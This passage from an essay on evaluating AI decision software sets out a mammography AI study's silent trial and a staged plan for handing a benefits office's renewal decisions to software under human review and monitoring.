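Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested software working without a person. They ran Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five British screening services and compared its decisions with those of the first radiologist or other specialist to read each examination. A cancer counted if anyone diagnosed it within 39 months, so the reference standard didn't depend only on what the original readers had noticed.

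The AI caught 54.1% of these cancers and the first readers caught 43.7%. Both figures are low because many of the cancers were found only years later. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first readers, a difference within the margin of five percentage points.

That margin looks generous for false alarms, although Kelly and colleagues call it stringent by the standards of earlier research. The first readers would wrongly recall about 480 of every 10,000 healthy women and the AI about 570, but the margin would have allowed the AI up to 980.

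The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 sites in London, on 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024. It wanted to recall far more women than the first readers did:

| | AI, first weeks | First readers, same weeks | AI, after adjustment | First readers, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

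After about two weeks, the researchers raised the score at which the AI would recall a woman. They had aimed to keep its recall rate within two points of the first readers' rate, and did so at one service but not the other. They had set the original threshold using examinations from years earlier, and they think it needed raising partly because the X-ray machines were newer, readers were recalling fewer women, and the mix of cases had changed.

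This is a good reason to run a system silently even after it has passed a large test on old cases. Nobody acted on the AI's answers, so it caused no unnecessary recalls while the researchers found the problem. But the run included only 73 cancers, too few to establish how many the AI would miss in current use. The system is also meant to replace the second of two readers, so even a perfect result wouldn't have shown how a service with no human reader would perform.

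### A staged plan for the benefits office

An office can combine these designs so that the software gains independence only as the evidence grows. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar path for software that helps choose heart drugs, running from past data through a silent trial and a randomised trial to long-term surveillance. Unlike Utah's agreement, the plan below sets pass marks in advance:

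| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed to move on | Finding that sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent trial | Caseworkers | The system passes with a one-point margin on 2,420 random cases, and a two-point margin on 600 from each sizeable group | It is worse by more than a margin, or makes errors no competent caseworker would make: back to the vendor |
| 2. Reviewed launch, three months | Caseworkers approve each decision | The system passes again on a random tenth that caseworkers decide blind, and reviewers catch at least 75% of 200 seeded errors | It fails on the blind tenth, or stops far more payments than in stage 1: back to stage 1 |
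| 3. Random sampling, five months | The system, except for 500 random renewals a month | The system passes on the 2,500 random renewals | In one month, the panel rules against the system at least eight times more often than against caseworkers: back to stage 2 |
| 4. Monitoring with alarms | The system, except for 200 random renewals a month | None, as this is the last stage | The panel confirms that an alarm reflects more serious errors: back to stage 2 |

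The reviewers in stage 2 protect claimants while the office learns how the software behaves in use. If they miss too many seeded errors, the office should fix the review before moving on, because it may need to return to it later. In stage 3, a system as accurate as the caseworkers would set off the alarm in about one month in 20. If its error rate doubled to 4%, it would set off the alarm in about two-thirds of months.

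The system has to pass the main test three times. If it performs as well as the professionals and its errors are unrelated to theirs, it has an 80% chance of passing each time but only about a 51% chance of passing all three. If half its errors overlap with theirs, its chances with the same number of cases rise to 97% each time and about 90% overall. An inconclusive result should therefore lead to a larger sample rather than a rejection, as long as the office decides beforehand how often it may try again.

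If the system escalates a fifth of renewals, the comparison should cover only those it would decide alone. The caseworkers' error rate on those files is probably below 2%, so the office would have to measure that rate and recalculate the sample size.

A trial needs a minimum number of people from each group because a random sample includes few people from small groups. Kelly and colleagues studied almost 116,000 women but found only 21 cancers among those of mixed ethnicity. They estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group would be enough to measure a difference to within five points. In the benefits office, about 400 renewals a month come from people who have just left a job, so collecting 600 would take six weeks even if the trial included every one.

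The panel's members shouldn't work for the vendor or for the managers whose budget depends on the result, and the vendor shouldn't choose the cases. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the lead author worked at Google, which made the system, and the researchers who collected and analysed the data knew which results were the AI's. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

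A new version goes back to stage 1, though the retest can be quicker. The office can run both versions on last month's 10,000 renewals. If the versions differ on 200, the panel can read all 200 and learn whether the change did more good than harm. A short silent run on new cases should follow, because old files may not contain the situations that the new version handles badly. The office should not share its test cases with the vendor, who could tune the software to them.

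### The methods compared

The costs here are for the office's 10,000 renewals a month:

| Method | Errors it stops | What it measures | Main blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Those the reviewer catches | Overrides, and the catch rate if the office seeds errors | Errors the reviewer accepts | Nine full-time caseworkers |
| Human on the loop | Those someone notices in time | Interventions and escalations | Confident errors | About two caseworkers if they check only escalated cases |
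| Spot check | Few, since most have taken effect | The system's error rate | Rare harms, and errors the checker misses | About half a caseworker for 600 files, plus a panel |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Later ones, if someone repairs the fault | Changes in decisions, complaints and outcomes | Steady errors that nobody reports | Mostly analysts' time |
| Direct testing | None in a silent trial, unless the panel corrects caseworkers | The difference between the system and professionals | Errors the panel shares, and later changes | A panel, plus caseworkers' time after launch |

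### Objections to direct testing

The most common objection to these tests is their expense, which is often a fair objection to randomised trials. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because randomised ones cost so much. In the office's silent trial, the system and the professionals would disagree on about 95 of 2,420 cases if their errors were unrelated. If three panel members each spent half an hour on each of those cases and on each of 200 agreed cases, they would need about 440 hours in total, compared with about 1,330 hours a month for caseworkers to review every renewal.

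A small office can't do this alone. With 40 renewals a month, it would need five years to collect 2,420 cases. It could pool cases with other offices that use the same software, and run a short silent trial of its own to look for local problems like the ones in London. If it can't do even that, it should say that it can't show the system is no worse, and keep people in charge of the decisions that could do most harm.

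A second objection is that professionals make poor judges of software, because the panel may share the caseworkers' mistakes. The panel will then mark the system down when it correctly spots something both groups have overlooked. A system trained on caseworkers' past decisions may also have learnt a prejudice that the panel shares, and the panel will mark the resulting decisions as correct. Later outcomes help where they exist, as interval cancers did in Sweden. Where they don't, the office can include panel members from outside the profession's usual training. Some of the problem will remain, but it also affects every other check that relies on expert judgement.

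The hardest objection to answer is that software changes faster than trials can finish. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of its software from 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. An office can refuse updates until it has retested them, but it can't safely delay a security repair for months. The continuing lottery helps by producing new comparisons every month. But at 500 cases a month, it takes about five months to collect 2,420, so the office could never finish testing a version that the vendor replaces sooner. The office could send a quarter of its renewals to caseworkers and finish in a month, or use the contract to limit how often the vendor changes the software.
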